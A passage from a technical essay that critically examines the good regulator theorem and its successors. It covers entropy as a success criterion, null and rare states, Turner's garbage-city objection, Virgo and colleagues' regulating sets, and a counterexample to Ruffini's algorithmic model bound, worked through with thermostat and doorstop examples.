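Under an ordinary average-case criterion, each outcome has a fixed loss and the regulator minimises the expected loss. Entropy can also be written as an expected loss, but the loss for each outcome then depends on the policy.

Let q be any set of probabilities for the outcomes, chosen in advance, and let the loss for outcome z be −log₂ q(z). This is the log loss used to score forecasts, which is large when the forecast gave the outcome a low probability. If the policy actually produces the outcomes with probabilities p(z), the expected loss is

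E[−log₂ q(Z)] = H(Z) + Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z)/q(z)]

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from q. It is never negative. Since ln u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, the reversed sum Σ p(z) log₂ [q(z)/p(z)] is at most Σ [q(z) − p(z)] / ln 2, taken over the outcomes that occur, and this is at most zero. The divergence vanishes when q = p. It follows that

H(Z) = min over q of E[−log₂ q(Z)]

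The entropy of a policy is therefore its expected log loss under the forecast q that best fits its outcomes. If q is instead uniform over n outcomes, the log loss is log₂ n bits for every outcome, which is Ashby's variety in logarithmic form. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use this special case in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* to describe low entropy as distance from the uniform distribution.

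With a fixed q, the regulator could treat each state separately and pick whichever reachable outcome had the smaller loss. It can't do this when q has to fit the results, because the losses then depend on the whole policy. In the row of the table where C and D have probability 0.2 each and A and B 0.3 each, running the pump in A and B puts the room at 20° with probability 0.6. The loss is then 0.737 bits for 20° and 2.322 bits for each of the other temperatures, so running the pump gives the smaller loss in both states. If the pump is off in A and B, 20° never occurs, so its loss is infinite, while the loss for 18° and 22° is 1 bit each. Leaving the pump off then gives the smaller loss in both states.

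Only total entropy distinguishes the two policies. It is 1.371 bits with the pump on and 1 bit with it off. Switching the pump off in only A or only B raises the entropy to 1.485 bits, so a designer who started with the pump on and changed the policy one state at a time would not find the better policy, which requires both changes together.

Wentworth noticed this dependence in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, where he called entropy minimisation a qualitatively different problem from maximising expected utility. He compared it to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In the discussion of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood later explained that he took up the problem partly because of this suggestion, but found that no such difficulty blocked the theorem. The dependence does, however, make the best map harder to find.

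In some applications there is a good reason to base the measure of success on the results themselves. Cardinal and colleagues describe a genetics problem in which a laboratory has incomplete readings of people's DNA and wants to assign each reading to a compatible underlying sequence, called a haplotype. The best assignment would favour common haplotypes, but nobody knows in advance which ones are common, so the laboratory must estimate their frequencies from the assignment itself. Maximising the likelihood of the data then amounts to minimising entropy. The owner of a heat pump has no comparable reason, because how much a temperature of 18° matters does not depend on how often the pump produces it.

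Even a search of only the deterministic policies can be impractically long, since a thousand states with two actions in each allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. Krishna and colleagues prove that finding the minimum entropy is NP-hard, even to within some fixed number of bits, so no fast method can handle every case unless P = NP. Their proof uses a set-cover problem with equally likely elements, which is similar to the heat pump example but larger.

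A simple shortcut is to take the outcome that the most remaining states allow, assign all of those states to it, and repeat. According to Cardinal and colleagues, this greedy method always comes within 1.44 bits of the minimum, and guaranteeing a smaller gap is NP-hard. For the pump with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, it assigns 20° first and ends up 0.371 bits above the minimum.

Whether deterministic policies are sufficient depends on how the score uses entropy. Akshay and colleagues require the entropy of a changing system to stay below a limit at every moment after a warm-up period. In one of their examples, choosing an action with probability 0.7 satisfies the limit, although neither deterministic strategy does. A mixture can't have lower entropy than both of its parts at any single moment, but it can have a lower peak over time if one part has its highest entropy early and the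 other late. The 1970 argument against randomness therefore does not apply to an entropy limit that must hold over time.

### Streets full of garbage

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that minimal entropy has little to do with good regulation. He imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator could try to remove the garbage, but chance events would sometimes make it fail, so the outcome would vary. A regulator that does nothing leaves the streets always full of garbage, and it counts as good under the entropy criterion because that outcome never varies.

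In Turner's case, p(S) makes no difference to which policy is optimal, because the regulator can produce garbage in every state. If cleaning works on 90 percent of days, the entropy of the outcome is 0.469 bits, and if it works on 99.9 percent, the entropy is 0.011 bits. Doing nothing always leaves garbage, so the entropy is 0 bits in both cases. Doing nothing is therefore optimal under every distribution, even though nobody would want that policy.

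One commenter replied that "good regulator" means good at keeping the output regular, and that Conant and Ashby had defined success this way and never claimed that it tracked utility. This answers the objection that the theorem is wrong, but not the objection that its title and its claims about brains suggest something more valuable. Harwood, answering a similar complaint under his own post, said that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. His example was a thermostat that averages 25° by varying evenly between −25° and 75°, which is worse than one that stays near 25°. He was right to say "often" rather than "always", because in the room with four equally likely states, reaching 20° more often requires higher entropy.

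Wentworth's more ambitious reply was that the theorem does not restrict which variable's entropy the regulator minimises, so a designer can choose one that encodes utility. If utility U has an upper bound, subtracting a constant ensures that U is never positive. The new outcome Z can then be a list of coin flips whose entropy, given U, is −U bits. For example, a utility of −3 produces three fair flips, and a biased coin can supply any fraction of a bit. Lower utility means more entropy in the flips, so Wentworth concluded that minimising H(Z) is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

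The equivalence is not exact. For any two variables, H(Z) = H(Z|U) + I(Z;U), where I(Z;U) is the mutual information between them. By construction H(Z|U) = −E[U], so

H(Z) = −E[U] + I(Z;U)

The extra term is zero only if Z is independent of U. Different utilities produce different numbers of random flips, so Z is independent of U only if the policy always yields the same utility. The conversion therefore adds a penalty when the utility varies.

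Turner's city shows that the penalty can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose clean streets have utility 0, garbage has utility −1, and cleaning works on half of all days. Never cleaning has an expected utility of −1 and always produces one coin flip, for an entropy of 1 bit. Cleaning has an expected utility of −0.5, but it produces no flip with probability 0.5, heads with probability 0.25 and tails with probability 0.25, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. Even after the conversion, never cleaning has the lower entropy, despite its lower expected utility.

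Multiplying all utilities by a large number m before the conversion reduces the problem. The entropy becomes −mE[U] + I(Z;U), and the mutual information is at most log₂ k if there are k levels of utility. With m = 10, never cleaning has 10 bits and cleaning has 6, so cleaning correctly ranks first. This fits Wentworth's post, which calls the two goals only "roughly" equivalent. The required m depends on the probabilities, so a designer needs to know something about p(S) to choose it. When cleaning works on half of all days, any m above 2 is enough, but when it works on 1 percent of days, m has to exceed 8. The requirement grows without limit as success becomes rarer.

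Another commenter proposed an exact version, in which the number of flips also depends on the outcome's probability, through log₂ p(z). In the city, one suitable rule gives 1 − u + log₂ p(u) flips for utility u. Never cleaning then has an entropy of 2 bits and cleaning has 1.5 bits, which is the right order. But garbage produces two flips if it is there every day and one if it is there on half of the days. The commenter acknowledged that it is odd for the number of flips to depend on the probabilities that the regulator is supposed to control. The commenter also acknowledged that the number of flips must not become negative, which limits how rare an outcome can be.

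Turner accepted that Wentworth's construction should work if the outcome can be random and the regulator does not have to observe everything. The 1970 proof rules out both possibilities, which Harwood's generalisation allows. Turner still thought Conant and Ashby should have justified their choice of entropy themselves.

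## System states with zero or tiny probability

The three-way switch described earlier can hold its room at 20° in all weather. Suppose an installer wired it correctly for cold and mild days but wrongly for hot ones. Under the 1970 criterion, the seriousness of this fault depends on how often hot days occur and how much the resulting temperatures vary, but not on how hot the room gets.

### States that never occur

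Suppose first that hot days have probability 0. Harwood's 2024 explainer, *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, splits the probability of an outcome into a part from one chosen state and a part from all the others. If r is the only action that leads to outcome z in state s, then

p(z) = p(z | S ≠ s) p(S ≠ s) + p(r | s) p(s)

When p(s) = 0, the last term is zero whatever the policy does in s. The unit's behavior on hot days therefore doesn't affect p(Z) or H(Z), so heating, idling, cooling and every random mixture of the three are optimal.

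Conant and Ashby did not allow for null states, which have zero probability. According to their lemma, for every state s in S, the set of outcomes ψ(r, s), taken over all actions r with p(r, s) > 0, has exactly one element. But if s is a null state, the joint probability p(r, s) is zero for every action, so the set is empty and the lemma is false as written. Their paraphrase uses the conditional probability p(r | s) instead, and it fails for a different reason. If hot days have zero probability, a unit that would toss a coin on hot days to choose between heating and idling is still optimal, even though it gives positive conditional probability to two actions with different outcomes. The proof does not exclude this unit, because a null state has no joint probability to move from one outcome to another.

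Later accounts repeat the omission. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth states that always producing the more probable of two outcomes gives strictly lower entropy, but if the state has probability zero, the entropy stays the same. In an explainer, Harwood says that the argument makes no assumptions about the probability distribution over S, but it does need the state in question to have positive probability.

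Restricting the lemma to the support repairs it. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, include this restriction in a related result. They treat a controller as a channel that turns a system's initial state into a final one, and they ask when the controller can steer the system exactly. They measure this with the average control loss, which is the uncertainty about the final state that remains once the initial state and the control are known, averaged over initial states and minimized over policies. If the average is zero, every term with positive weight must be zero, because entropies of discrete variables are never negative, but terms with zero weight can take any value. Touchette and Lloyd therefore claim perfect control only "over the support of X", where X is the initial state.

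The theorem still holds without the restriction, because it requires only that some optimal policy be a map from states to actions. In a null state, a designer can give any action probability 1 without changing H(Z), so a map h on all of S still exists. But the choice of action in each null state is arbitrary, so with m actions and k null states there are mᵏ ways to complete the map, all with the same H(Z). Three actions and ten null states, for example, allow 59,049 completions.

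The requirement that the regulator be the "simplest" does not rule out any of the completions, because all of them are deterministic. Thobani's version, that H(R|S) be zero, is weaker still. H(R|S) weights the uncertainty in each state by p(s), so choosing a response at random in a null state adds nothing to it. An engineer might prefer the completion that needs the least wiring, but that is a different kind of simplicity from determinism.

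*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood's extension to regulators with partial information, has the same gap for observations that never occur. The regulator's action on such an observation does not affect the overall distribution of outcomes, so only the ban on needless randomness applies. The extension also concludes that the action is a function of the posterior, but the posterior is undefined here because calculating it would mean dividing by the observation's probability, which is zero. This conclusion therefore does not restrict the action either.

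A state that is missing from the records may still have positive probability. If a kind of weather occurs on average once in fifty years, there is about a 37 percent chance that fifty years of daily records contain no example of it. A designer who estimated p(S) from records that lack it would treat it as a null state, and the entropy criterion would permit any response to it.

### Continuous states and outcomes

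If S is the outdoor temperature measured as a real number, every exact temperature has probability zero, so a lemma restricted to states of positive probability would apply to none of them. A designer could change the unit's response at every whole number of degrees without changing H(Z).

The lemma therefore has to concern sets of states. Let B be the set of outdoor temperatures at which an optimal unit divides its probability between different outcomes, and suppose that the number of possible outcomes is finite. If B had positive probability, the unit would divide its probability between the same two outcomes on a set of temperatures with positive probability. Moving some of that probability to the more common outcome would lower the entropy, but an optimal unit already has the lowest possible entropy. B must therefore have probability zero. It may still contain infinitely many temperatures,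 and the unit may behave in any way at those temperatures.

Continuous outcomes cause a separate problem. Touchette and Lloyd point out that a continuous variable concentrated at a single point has an entropy of −∞, not 0. Suppose a unit brings the room to exactly 20° on 1 percent of days and scatters the temperature widely on the rest. If we replace the exact value with an interval of width w, the interval contributes a term of 0.01 log₂ w to the entropy, which falls without limit as w shrinks. This unit's entropy is therefore −∞, the same as a perfect unit's, which makes minimal entropy useless as a standard. Touchette and Lloyd avoid the problem by dividing the range of values into small cells, as a thermometer that reads to a tenth of a degree does, and asking only that the final state fall in the right cell.

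### The entropy cost of a rare failure

Now suppose hot days have a small positive probability ε. However small ε is, the unit must produce 20° on hot days as well to reach the minimum of 0 bits. Cooling is therefore the only optimal action on hot days even if ε is one in a million, whereas all three actions are optimal if ε is zero.

The entropy itself does not jump in this way. If the unit fails on every hot day and all failures lead to the same outcome, the entropy is

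h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

For small ε, the second term is close to ε log₂ e, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms, so the total is close to ε log₂(e/ε). The last column of the table gives the entropy when the failures are spread evenly over eight outcomes instead of sharing one.

| Probability of failure (ε) | Entropy, one failure outcome | Entropy divided by ε | Entropy, eight failure outcomes |
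|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 bits | 4.7 | 0.769 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.0808 bits | 8.1 | 0.1108 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.0114 bits | 11.4 | 0.0144 bits |
| 0.000001 | 0.000021 bits | 21.4 | 0.000024 bits |

When the failure rate ε is small, the entropy is larger than ε by a factor of about log₂(e/ε). This factor grows as failures become rarer, because a rarer failure is more surprising when it happens. But it grows too slowly to offset the fall in ε, so the entropy goes to zero along with the failure rate. When the failure rate falls by a factor of 1,000, from one in a thousand to one in a million, the entropy falls by a factor of about 530.

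Suppose a designer accepts any unit whose entropy is within 0.01 bits of the minimum. This tolerance permits failure in states with a total probability of about 0.00086. For a thermostat that faces one state a day, that is about one failure every three years. The limit is the same whether the failures come from a single state or from a thousand much rarer ones, as long as they all lead to the same outcome.

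Failures that lead to different outcomes cost more. The explainer gives a formula for the entropy of a mixture of two variables with no outcomes in common. Applied to a unit that otherwise always produces 20°, it becomes

H(Z) = h(ε) + ε H(F)

where H(F) is the entropy of the outcome on the days when the unit fails. If there are k equally likely failure outcomes, H(F) is log₂ k. With ε at 0.001, spreading the failures over a thousand outcomes adds about 0.01 bits and nearly doubles the total. A tolerance of 0.01 bits would then permit failure with a probability of only about 0.00044. But for any fixed k, this extra cost also vanishes as ε goes to zero.

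Touchette and Lloyd's average control loss behaves similarly. Suppose one initial state has probability 0.001, and in that state the controls have no effect and the system is equally likely to end up in any of eight final states. That state adds only 0.003 bits to the average loss.

### The size of the harm

The formula for h(ε) contains the probability of failure but not the temperature that results. A thermostat that keeps the room at 20° on 999 days in a thousand has an entropy of 0.0114 bits whether the room reaches 21° or 177° on the remaining day.

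The next table compares four faults, each occurring with probability 0.001 in a room that is otherwise always at 20°. The mean square is the average of the squared misses.

| Temperature on failure | H(Z) | Mean square | Root-mean-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21° | 0.0114 bits | 0.001 | 0.03° |
| 36° | 0.0114 bits | 0.256 | 0.51° |
| 177° | 0.0114 bits | 24.6 | 5.0° |
| 18°, 19°, 21° or 22°, equally likely | 0.0134 bits | 0.0025 | 0.05° |

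The fault in the last row never changes the room's temperature by more than 2°, but it has the highest entropy of the four because its results vary. By the entropy criterion, a unit that occasionally heats the room to 177° is better than one that occasionally misses by a degree or two in either direction.

A miss of m degrees with probability ε adds εm² to the mean square, so the size of the miss matters. But if the room reaches 177° with a probability of one in a million, the root-mean-square is only 0.16°. Failures that rare would each have to miss by 1,000° to produce a root-mean-square of even 1°. A designer who cares more about large misses can raise them to a higher power, or penalize particular temperatures more heavily. The designer can't adjust H(Z) in a similar way without first changing what counts as an outcome.

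### Exact and near optima

If a constant outcome is possible, a regulator that achieves exactly the minimum outcome entropy must produce the same outcome in every state with positive probability. A regulator within a small tolerance of the minimum can fail to do so in any set of states whose total probability is low enough, and it can also choose its responses at random there. The 1970 theorem covers only exact optima, so it does not imply that a regulator with an outcome entropy of 0.0114 bits is a deterministic function of the state.

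Real regulators are usually nearly optimal at best. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that regulators that respond to errors cannot reach zero entropy. *The Algorithmic Regulator* gives the example of an on/off thermostat, which typically lets the temperature cycle within a narrow band instead of settling at zero error. The paper still counts the thermostat as a regulator because its own criterion treats regulation as a matter of degree.

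Even where an exact optimum exists, ordinary experience may not lead to it. Conant and Ashby suggested that the model inside a successful regulator might not have been built deliberately but "simply developed as the regulator was improved". Suppose an engineer improves a thermostat by comparing the entropy of its recorded temperatures before and after each change. If the unit fails with a probability of one in a million each day, there is a 98 percent chance that fifty years of records contain no failure. In that case the recorded entropy is 0 bits, the same as for a perfect unit, and the engineer has no reason to look for the fault. Repeated improvement should correct the unit's behaviour in common weather long before it does so in the rarest kinds.

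Imperfect sensors weaken the requirement further, because an exactly optimal regulator handles rare states correctly only if it can identify them reliably enough. Suppose that one day in a million is hot, the rest are mild, and the unit's only input is an alarm for hot weather. The alarm sounds on every hot day, but also on one mild day in 10,000, so when it sounds, the day has only about a 1 percent chance of being hot. A unit that cools whenever the alarm sounds handles every hot day correctly but chills the room to 12° on mild days with false alarms, which gives an entropy of about 0.0015 bits. A unit that ignores the alarm and always idles leaves the room at 28° on every hot day, but its entropy is only about 0.00002 bits. No policy available to the unit has lower entropy, so always idling is exactly optimal in the setting of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

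A different theorem does cover regulators that fall short of the optimum. *When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling*, a 2025 guide to a result of Touchette and Lloyd, contrasts it on this point with the good regulator theorem. The result compares a regulator with "blind" policies, whose actions are independent of the state. It shows that

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(S; R)

where ΔH is the entropy of the system state minus the entropy of the outcome, ΔH_blind is the largest such reduction that any blind policy can achieve under any state distribution, and I(S; R) is the mutual information between state and action. Every bit of reduction beyond what a blind policy could manage requires at least one bit of information about the state.

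In the room with the three-way switch, any fixed action gives a different temperature for each kind of weather, so a blind policy can't reduce the entropy at all. The bound becomes I(S; R) ≥ H(S) − H(Z). If cold, mild and hot days have probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, H(S) is 0.981 bits, and a perfect unit must have at least that much information about the weather. A unit that mistakes hot days for cold ones has an outcome entropy of 0.0114 bits, so it must have at least 0.970 bits of information, which is almost exactly what it has. A near-optimal regulator must have nearly as much information about the state as a perfect one. But the bound averages information over p(S), and distinguishing hot days from cold ones adds only about 0.011 bits here. Occasional confusion between cold and mild days could cause the same small shortfall, so the bound does not identify the states in which the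 regulator fails.

### When a null state starts to occur

Suppose hot days have had probability 0 for many years, and the climate then changes so that a tenth of days are hot. A unit wired to cool on hot days still has an entropy of 0 bits. A unit wired to idle or to heat on them now has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and on those days the room reaches 28° if the unit idles and 36° if it heats. All three units were optimal before the change, and their records were identical.

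Conant and Ashby's remark that the map h changes along with p(S) is true of the sequence of best regulators, one for each period, but it does not describe how an existing regulator would change its map. For the new period, the theorem implies that some optimal regulator is a map from states to actions, and in this room every optimal regulator brings hot days to the same temperature as other days. The theorem does not imply that the old regulator's map already had the right action for hot days, or that the old regulator could learn it. If k states had zero probability in the old period and only one of the m actions is right in each, then only one of the mᵏ previously optimal ways to fill in the map for those states will work in all of them.

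A designer who knew the outcome map could have wired the unit to cool on hot days before there were any. The designer would do this to keep the room at 20° in any weather that might occur, which is a worst-case criterion over a set of states larger than the support of p(S). Minimizing entropy under the old p(S) gives no reason to do it, because that distribution assigns hot days zero probability.

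Conant and Ashby interpreted p(S) as relative frequency, so whether a state is null can also depend on when the period ends. Suppose the first hot day comes on the last day of a ten-year period, and the unit heats the room to 36°. Over the full ten years, hot days have a relative frequency of 1 in 3,652, the entropy is about 0.0036 bits, and the unit is not optimal. If the period ended a day earlier, the entropy would be 0 bits and the unit would be optimal.

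## Two definitions of regulation without a given distribution

The 1970 criterion weights every state by p(S), but two recent definitions of regulation do not. Virgo and colleagues require a system to stay inside a set of good states forever. *The Algorithmic Regulator*, by Giulio Ruffini, requires the record of a single run to become easier to describe. Each definition comes with a theorem meant to connect regulation to a model. But a doorstop counts as a good regulator under both, so removing the distribution is not enough to ensure that a good regulator has a richer model.

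### Two coupled machines

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model inside them. Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers these agents too. Conant and Ashby's regulator acts once, but here an agent and its environment keep affecting each other, in discrete steps and without chance. The agent is in some internal state x and the environment in some state y. Each step has three parts:

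- The agent takes the action a = r(x), which depends only on its own state.
- The environment moves to a new state y′ and produces a sensor reading s. A function e gives both, so (y′, s) = e(y, a).
- The agent moves to the new internal state u(x, s).

Suppose a heater warms a room by 1° per step when it is on, and the room cools by 1° per step when the heater is off. A sensor reads "cold" at 19° or below, "fine" at 20°, and "warm" at 21° or above. The thermostat has two internal states, on and off. It switches on when the reading is "cold", switches off when it is "warm", and otherwise stays as it is.

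An observer picks a good set G, which contains the acceptable pairs (x, y). For the thermostat, these are the pairs in which the room is between 19° and 21°. G can restrict the agent's state as well as the environment's, so the definition also covers an animal that regulates its own body temperature.

The agent is a good regulator if it has a regulating set R. This is a nonempty set of pairs that lies inside G and is forward-closed, meaning that whenever a pair is in R, so is the pair that follows it. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves G. The thermostat has a regulating set of four pairs, which it cycles through in this order: (on, 19°), (on, 20°), (off, 21°), (off, 20°).

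Virgo and colleagues reuse letters from the 1970 theorem with new meanings. R, which is an action in the theorem, is a set of pairs in their paper, and ψ, which is the outcome map in the theorem, is a map that gives the agent's beliefs.

### Beliefs as sets of possibilities

The belief map lists the environment states that R pairs with each agent state:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

When the thermostat is on, its belief is that the room is at 19° or 20°, and when it is off, that the room is at 20° or 21°.

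These sets deserve to be called beliefs only if they change sensibly as readings arrive. Someone who knows that the environment is in the set B, takes action a and receives reading s can narrow down the new state to

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B}

The belief map is consistent if, for every agent state x and every reading s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The new belief may include more states than the exact update, so the agent may forget things, but it may not rule out a state that is still possible. Suppose the thermostat is on and the sensor reads "fine". A room at 19° would have warmed to 20° and given this reading, while a room at 20° would have warmed to 21° and given "warm". The exact update is therefore {20°}. But the thermostat stays on, and its belief when it is on is still {19°, 20°}, so it has lost information that it doesn't need.

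The theorem also uses φ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ G}, the set of environment states acceptable when the agent is in state x. By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set R, exactly when ψ is consistent, at least one belief ψ(x) is non-empty, and every ψ(x) lies inside φ(x). An observer can then interpret the agent as believing at every step that its goal is met.

The proof matches these conditions with the three conditions on R. By the definition of ψ, R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty, and R lies inside G exactly when every ψ(x) lies inside φ(x). Forward closure means that for every x and every y in ψ(x), the next environment state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)), where s is the reading that comes with y′. For fixed x and s, the states y′ that follow from some y in ψ(x) and come with the reading s form the set update(ψ(x), r(x), s). Forward closure therefore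 means that this set lies inside ψ(u(x, s)), which is consistency. The argument also works in reverse.

The result holds for every good regulator, as in the title of the 1970 paper, and not only for the simplest ones. But the proof only redescribes R. The transition rule e comes from the observer's description of the environment, and the agent need not store it. The thermostat, for example, has one bit of memory and does not store the fact that the room warms by a degree per step.

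An observer who is free to choose G can also count any machine as a good regulator, by starting it anywhere and declaring all the pairs that follow to be good. Virgo and colleagues accept that goals, like beliefs, depend partly on the observer, but add that the patterns in a system's behaviour that make an interpretation possible are real.

### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop, which has one internal state, one action and one possible sensor reading. With only one x, R is in effect a set of environment states, such as all combinations of wind and door position in which the door stands open against the stop.

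The doorstop's belief ψ(x) is R. If the environment is in R now, it will be in R at the next step, so the doorstop can hold the same belief forever without breaking the updating rule. The wind's laws and the set R may be complicated, but neither depends on the doorstop's state, because that state never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and see no need to take it seriously.

Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects until one is left. The detective's beliefs change with the evidence, and the investigation depends on those changes. The theorem applies equally to both and does not identify which tasks need a regulator like the detective. The thermostat does need its two states, because a heater that is always on or always off would soon take the room out of G. But this follows from the details of the task,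 not from the theorem. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model.

### Inside and outside the regulating set

All pairs in R count equally, however seldom the system visits them. If a starting pair would lead the system to leave G even once in a million steps, that pair cannot belong to any regulating set. This worst-case criterion rules out the rare failures that the entropy criterion allows.

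The definition requires nothing outside R. Suppose a second thermostat is identical to the first, except that it switches the heater off if the sensor reads "cold" while the heater is on. This never happens inside R, because heating a room from 19° or 20° gives "fine" or "warm". The two thermostats therefore have the same regulating set and the same beliefs. Suppose someone then leaves a window open, and the room falls to 15° with the heater on. Once the window is shut, the first thermostat heats the room until it is back in R. The second switches the heater off at 16° and on again at 15°, so the room stays between those temperatures forever.

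R has the same role as the support of p(S) in the 1970 theorem, except that the observer chooses R. It can be any non-empty, forward-closed subset of G. The union of all such subsets is the largest regulating set, but Virgo and colleagues note that a smaller one may be much easier to identify. An observer who includes a pair in R must also include every pair that follows from it, but can leave out whole histories, such as those that begin with an open window.

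*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) leaves the observer less discretion. Under the internal model principle of control theory, a successful controller contains a model of whatever causes the disturbances. In the paper's version, success requires the system to eventually reach its target states and stay there, whatever state it starts in. The first thermostat meets that standard, but the second does not.

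### Regulation as compression

Ruffini scores a single run of N steps, in which the world W and the regulator R (here R is a program) exchange symbols while the world prints a string x of N bits. The string might record whether a door is open (0) or shut (1) at each step. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed universal computer that is given N as input. K(x) is a few bits for a string of N zeros and close to N for a typical string of N coin flips.

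The same world also runs with a null regulator, which sends only zeros. If a is the complexity of the output with the regulator and b the complexity without it, the gap is

Δ = b − a

The regulator is good if Δ is positive. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Ruffini suggests estimating a and b with a file compressor.

Suppose that the wind would open and shut a door over 1,000 steps in a pattern z with no regularity, and that a regulator can put a doorstop in place by sending a 1. Sending the 1 replaces z with 1,000 zeros, so Δ is close to 1,000 bits.

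Ruffini defines a model as shared algorithmic information:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

M(W:R) is the number of bits saved by describing the two programs together instead of separately. The regulator contains a model of the world if M(W:R) is positive, apart from small error terms. M(W:R) cannot be much larger than K(R), because a short program contains little information. The doorstop's program is "send 1", so it shares at most a few bits with a world whose program must contain all of z. The gap is about 1,000 bits, but the doorstop contains almost no model of the world.

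Ruffini concedes in an appendix that a gap in one run does not prove that M(W:R) is positive. The main theorem therefore concerns how probable different pairs of world and regulator are to someone who has seen only the output and the size of the gap.

### A prior over programs

Ruffini calls the framework "distribution-free", and the definition of Δ contains no probabilities, but the theorem needs a prior distribution over programs. A program p of |p| bits has prior probability 2^(−|p|), so each additional bit halves it. These probabilities add up to at most 1, because no valid program is the beginning of another.

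*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the closely related distribution 2^(−K(x)) as a rigorous form of Occam's razor. Up to a constant factor, it gives every object at least as much probability as any other distribution in a very broad class, which includes every named distribution with computable parameters. This makes it a natural prior for someone who knows nothing about the world, but using it still means choosing a prior, and an engineer who knows the weather records would choose a different one.

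Several programs may print the same string x, so its prior probability m(x) is a sum over all programs that print it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a string with three programs of the minimum length K(x) and four that are one bit longer. These seven programs contribute 3 × 2^(−K(x)) + 4 × 2^(−K(x)−1) = 5 × 2^(−K(x)) to m(x). By the coding theorem, m(x) never exceeds a fixed multiple of 2^(−K(x)), however long the string.

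Once someone has seen x, only the programs that print x remain possible. Bayes' rule gives each of them the posterior probability 2^(−|p|)/m(x), which is 2^(K(x)−|p|) up to a constant factor. For a pair of world and regulator, the exponent is

a − K(W, R) = a − K(W) − K(R) + M(W:R)

Anyone who has W can run it without the regulator, so K(W) is at least b minus a constant. Substituting this, and dropping K(R), which can only make the probability smaller, gives Ruffini's main bound:

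P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

Therefore, when the gap is large, any single pair that shares little information is very improbable. With a gap of 1,000 bits, the pair of the doorstop and one particular wind pattern has a posterior probability of about 2^(−1000).

### Many improbable explanations

Ruffini infers from this bound that the total probability of all pairs with M(W:R) ≤ Δ − k is at most C′ × 2^(−k), for some constant C′. A large gap would then make it almost certain that the regulator shares a lot of information with the world. The inference is invalid because the bound applies to each pair separately, and there may be so many pairs that their small probabilities add up to a large total.

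The doorstop provides a counterexample. For each of the 2^N strings z of N bits, let W_z be the world "if the regulator sends 1, print N zeros; otherwise print z". Fewer than one string in 500 has a complexity of N − 10 or less, so nearly all of these worlds have a gap close to N. Each world produces the observed zeros when paired with the regulator "send 1". The world and regulator in each pair share at most a few bits of information, and the pair takes about N bits to describe, so its posterior probability is about 2^(−N), as the main bound allows.

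But there are 2^N of these pairs, so their total probability is about 2^N × 2^(−N) = 1, up to a factor that does not depend on N. Pairs with almost no shared information therefore keep a fixed share of the posterior however large the gap becomes. The inferred bound would limit that share to about 2^(−N), so the bound is false for any choice of the constant C′.

Ruffini's appendix describes a similar world, in which the regulator triggers a simple output by sending zeros. The null regulator also sends zeros, so that world has no gap and does not test the bound. Changing the trigger to a 1 creates the gap.

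The appendix also contains a theorem about longer programs, but it does not rescue the inference. It states that the total posterior probability of all programs k bits longer than the shortest one falls in proportion to 2^(−k). But the proof's own count allows a number of such programs proportional to 2^k, each with a probability proportional to 2^(−k), and the product does not fall as k grows. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explains why long programs are so numerous. The shortest program that prints x together with a number n can be extended with arbitrary bits to a total length of n, and every choice of the added bits gives another program of length n for x.

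For some worlds, a simple output does force shared information. In one of Ruffini's examples, the world compares z with the regulator's signal bit by bit and prints a 0 wherever they agree. The output is all zeros only if the regulator sends z itself. More generally, if the regulator's whole program can be worked out from W and x, then, up to small terms,

K(x) ≥ K(R) − M(W:R)

A complex regulator with a simple output must then share most of its program with the world. For example, someone who held a door still by pushing back against every gust, but couldn't see or feel the wind, would need a record of the gusts, while a doorstop would hold the door still without one.

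Later work still relies on the general claim. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) cites the theorem as showing that a regulator "carries a model of what it regulates" and bases a definition of agency on it.

### Rare failures in a single run

Suppose a regulated system prints a million digits, all zeros except for a single 1 where the regulator failed. A program that prints this string usually has to specify the position of the 1, which takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. If the unregulated output has a complexity of a million bits, the failure reduces the gap between the regulated and unregulated complexities by only 0.002 percent. The failure adds about as much when measured by entropy, 21 bits over a million steps.

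The cost of further failures depends on how regular they are. The table leaves out small constants.

| Failures in a million steps | Added complexity |
|---|---|
| One, at an arbitrary step | 20 bits |
| 1,000, at irregular steps | 11,400 bits |
| 1,000, at equal intervals | at most 20 bits |
| One at every step | 0 bits |

A thousand failures at equal intervals take no more bits to describe than one unexpected failure, because a program needs only the interval and the starting point, at about 10 bits each. As with entropy, a regulator that fails in the same way at every step scores as well as a perfect one. Ruffini's proposal to use the stream of errors as the output does not change this, since any constant error has a short description. If the N steps include no hot day, what the regulator would have done on one does not affect Δ.

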